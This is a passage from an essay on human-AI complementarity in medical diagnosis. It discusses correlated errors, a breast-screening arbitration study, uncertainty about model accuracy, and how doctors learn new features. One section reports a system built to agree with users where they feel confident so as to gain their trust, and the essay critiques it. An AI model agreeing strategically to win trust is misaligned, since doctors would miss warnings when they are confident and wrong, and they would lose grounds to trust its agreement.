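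Pairing a model with people can improve accuracy more than pairing it with a second model. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), groups of three people answered 62.5% of questions about AI safety correctly, and a model answered 65.3%. The people's errors correlated with the model's at 0.41, while two models' errors correlated at 0.60. Always picking the right answer when the two disagreed would have raised accuracy to 78% to 79% for people and a model, and to 75% for two models.

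### Do shared features bring shared errors?

A doctor and a model can both look for clouding in the lungs and still misdiagnose different patients if one requires more clouding than the other before diagnosing pneumonia. Using the same features therefore does not necessarily push the correlation between their errors towards 1.

Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?*, compared measures of similarity to people across 42 image classifiers. Agreement with people's importance maps did not correlate significantly with any other measure, including error consistency. This is weak evidence that the measures are independent, because the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons and a correlation had to be about 0.5 to count as significant. They also compared networks that were already trained. A more direct test would measure how strongly a network's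 errors correlate with doctors' errors before and after training on human features, and nobody seems to have published one for medical images.

Matching human features may be worthwhile under distribution shift, even if it raises the correlation between the model's errors and the doctor's. For example, a model that relies partly on a shortcut might miss 10% of cancers at its own hospital, where the doctor also misses 10%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, together they miss 3.7%. A model with human features that also misses 10%, but has a correlation of 0.5 with the doctor, would bring the joint miss rate to 5.5%. At a new hospital, the shortcut fails and the first model misses 30%. If the correlations stay the same, the first pair now misses 7.1%, while the second still misses 5.5%. The better choice therefore depends on how well the model's other features predict at other hospitals,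 as well as on how much they differ from the doctor's.

### Evidence that a doctor can check

When only the model finds a cancer, the patient benefits only if someone acts on the finding. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested this step with Google's AI on mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. When a case needed arbitration, for example because the first reader and the AI disagreed, a pair of human readers made the final decision. The table shows the share of cancers that led to a recall. The "before" columns count a recall by either reader.

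| Cancers | Two humans, before → after arbitration | Human and AI, before → after arbitration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 55.7% → 48.0% | 65.4% → 49.2% |
| Interval cancers | 15.4% → 5.9% | 32.4% → 8.8% |
| Found at the next screening | 12.8% → 5.5% | 34.0% → 8.1% |

Arbitration removed nearly all of the AI's advantage. The readers overruled 93 of the AI's correct recalls, and Warren and colleagues suggest that they may not have been able to see the AI's reasons. But the readers also had good reasons to doubt the AI. In 36 of the 84 cases where the cancer's location was known, the AI had marked the wrong place. The readers could also compare earlier mammograms, which the AI did not use, and they overruled 2,307 of its false recalls. Making the AI's evidence easier to check might have led the readers to accept some of the 93 correct recalls, but accepting every recall would have sent thousands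 of healthy women for more tests.

One response is to put accuracy first. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and a patient benefits from having a cancer detected early even if no one can explain how it was detected. Warren and colleagues mention the option of sending the AI's most confident recalls to further tests without arbitration.

Hatherley (2023), in *Data over dialogue*, argues that the risks of medical AI also depend on how doctors and patients relate to the system and to each other, so accuracy alone is not enough. Doctors have to explain a patient's options and obtain informed consent. A patient who is told only that the computer recommends a biopsy has little to question or take to another doctor, unlike one who is shown a suspicious mass. Hatherley predicts that medical AI will weaken trust and communication, but does not measure this effect.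 Some patients would accept a worse conversation in return for an earlier diagnosis.

Familiar features may also make failures easier to foresee. When Kelly and colleagues ran the AI alongside normal screening without affecting care, it at first recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women at two services, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The researchers had to reset its threshold. In their earlier data, a newer scanner from the same manufacturer had raised the AI's recall rate from 6.3% to 10.9%. A radiologist can anticipate that dense tissue will hide a tumour, but would have had little reason to expect a newer scanner to have this effect. It is unknown whether training on human features would have prevented the higher recall rates.

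### The cost of not knowing how good the model is

A meta-analysis of 106 studies, which Guo, Wu and Yiu cite, found that people with AI help did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that even a perfectly rational person can have trouble benefiting. If the person knows exactly how good the AI is, any new information in its predictions helps. If not, giving the AI some weight is guaranteed to improve the person's numerical estimates only when

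$$\gamma < \delta\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\phi_H \mid \theta)}{\operatorname{Var}(\phi_H)}$$

Here $\delta$ is the lowest possible covariance between the AI's predictions and the truth, and $\gamma$ is the highest possible covariance between its errors and the person's. The fraction is the share of the variation in the person's estimates $\phi_H$ that doesn't come from the truth $\theta$. With $\delta = 0.4$ and a fraction of 0.25, for example, $\gamma$ has to be below 0.1. If the person's judgement is better, the fraction is smaller, so $\gamma$ has to be lower.

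Byun and Wilder found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated on forecasting and social science questions. Telling the models to focus on factors that others may have missed reduced the correlation but didn't reliably remove it.

Training on human features could raise $\gamma$, which makes the condition for a guaranteed gain harder to meet. But if doctors can check the model's evidence, they may be able to justify a higher $\delta$, which makes the condition easier to meet.

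### Familiar evidence now or better evidence later

People can also learn to use new features. Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, analyse an algorithm that chooses which test results a doctor sees, while the doctor makes the prediction. Each test $i$ has a true weight $a_i$, and the doctor gives it the weight $h_i$. In their model, the doctor's expected squared error is

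$$\sum_{i\ \text{shown}} (a_i - h_i)^2 + \sum_{i\ \text{hidden}} a_i^2$$

Hiding a test from the doctor loses the information it would have provided, but showing it can introduce error if the doctor misreads it. In an example from Noti and colleagues, the true weights of three tests are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but the doctor uses 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. The most informative test is therefore also the one the doctor misjudges most. They then assume that the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once.

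| Tests shown | Error, first patient | Error, each later patient | Total for three patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second and third | 0.0925 | 0.09 | 0.2725 |
| All three | 0.2525 | 0 | 0.2525 |

Leaving out the test that the doctor misjudges is better for one or two patients, but showing everything is better from the third patient on. In general, the more weight the algorithm gives to future patients, the more informative the tests it selects.

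This weakens the case for permanent matching, since doctors may later use features that they can't use today. But the total treats patients as interchangeable, and the first patient bears all the harm of teaching the doctor. The main analysis also assumes that the algorithm has the true weights. If it had instead learned to predict pneumonia from a hospital's marker, the doctor would learn that shortcut from it. And the doctor can learn only from results that a person can read, which rules out the unexplained signal in the retina for now.

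### Who decides which features are allowed?

A developer could forbid known shortcuts and let the model use everything else, as the 2017 gradient penalty and some forms of input masking do. A feature then counts as legitimate until someone objects to it, so whoever draws up the list, usually the developer or an auditor, decides what the model may not use. This approach would have kept the signals in the retina and the knee, but it also keeps every shortcut that nobody has noticed. Drawing up the list is not a purely technical task, because a patient's sex can be a shortcut in one diagnosis and a real risk factor in another.

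Another option is to require the model to match experts only where they agree with each other. An explanation loss could, for example, apply only to regions that at least four of five radiologists had marked or ruled out. Given how much GazeRIB's readers differed in where they looked, this would leave the model considerable freedom, and it would tend to do so in hard cases. When 14 radiologists described the cancers in van Winkel and colleagues' study, their agreement was poor to fair. But this rule relies on consensus within the profession, and experts with the same training can share a blind spot. For example, radiologists could all give a knee the same grade and all miss the source of the pain.

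In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) apply a similar idea to answers instead of features. They assume that people follow their own judgement when they feel confident, and lose trust in an AI that contradicts them then. Their system therefore switches between a model that agrees with people where they are confident and one trained to be accurate where they are unsure.

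For instance, a doctor might be right in 60% of the cases where they are uncertain, and an AI in 90% of them. If the AI contradicts the doctor in 30% of the cases where the doctor is confident, the doctor follows it in only 70% of the uncertain cases. The doctor then gets $0.7 \times 90\% + 0.3 \times 60\% = 81\%$ of all the uncertain cases right. If the AI contradicts the doctor in 5% of confident cases, the doctor follows it in 95% of uncertain ones and gets 88.5% of the uncertain cases right.

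On an image task built from real data on people's accuracy and confidence, the switching system raised team accuracy by up to 9% compared with an ordinary AI. That result depends on how well the assumptions about trust describe real people. The AI can also disagree only when the user is unsure, so it gives no warning when a doctor is confident and wrong. A doctor who learned that the AI was designed to agree to build trust would have good reason to discount its agreement.

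A developer could also let the model use unfamiliar evidence but flag it for people to study. The closest example in practice flags unfamiliar answers rather than features. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, senior readers re-examined 1,345 mammograms that only the AI had found suspicious. They recalled 55 of the women and found 11 more cancers, or 20% of recalls, close to the centre's usual 21.9%. Most of the extra readings took no longer than a routine one.

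Studying the features themselves takes longer. One team trained a network to tell sex from the retinas of people with diabetes, mainly to learn how the disease differs between women and men, which is a good use for an unexplained signal. But the search for an explanation can take years, as it has with the retina, and someone has to decide whether the model may use the signal in the meantime. Patients have a claim to a say in that decision, alongside developers, doctors and regulators, because they bear the risk that the signal is a shortcut if the model uses it, and some of them lose an earlier diagnosis if it doesn't. A reasonable condition for using such a signal is that it predicts confirmed outcomes, not just doctors' labels, at hospitals that played no part in training.
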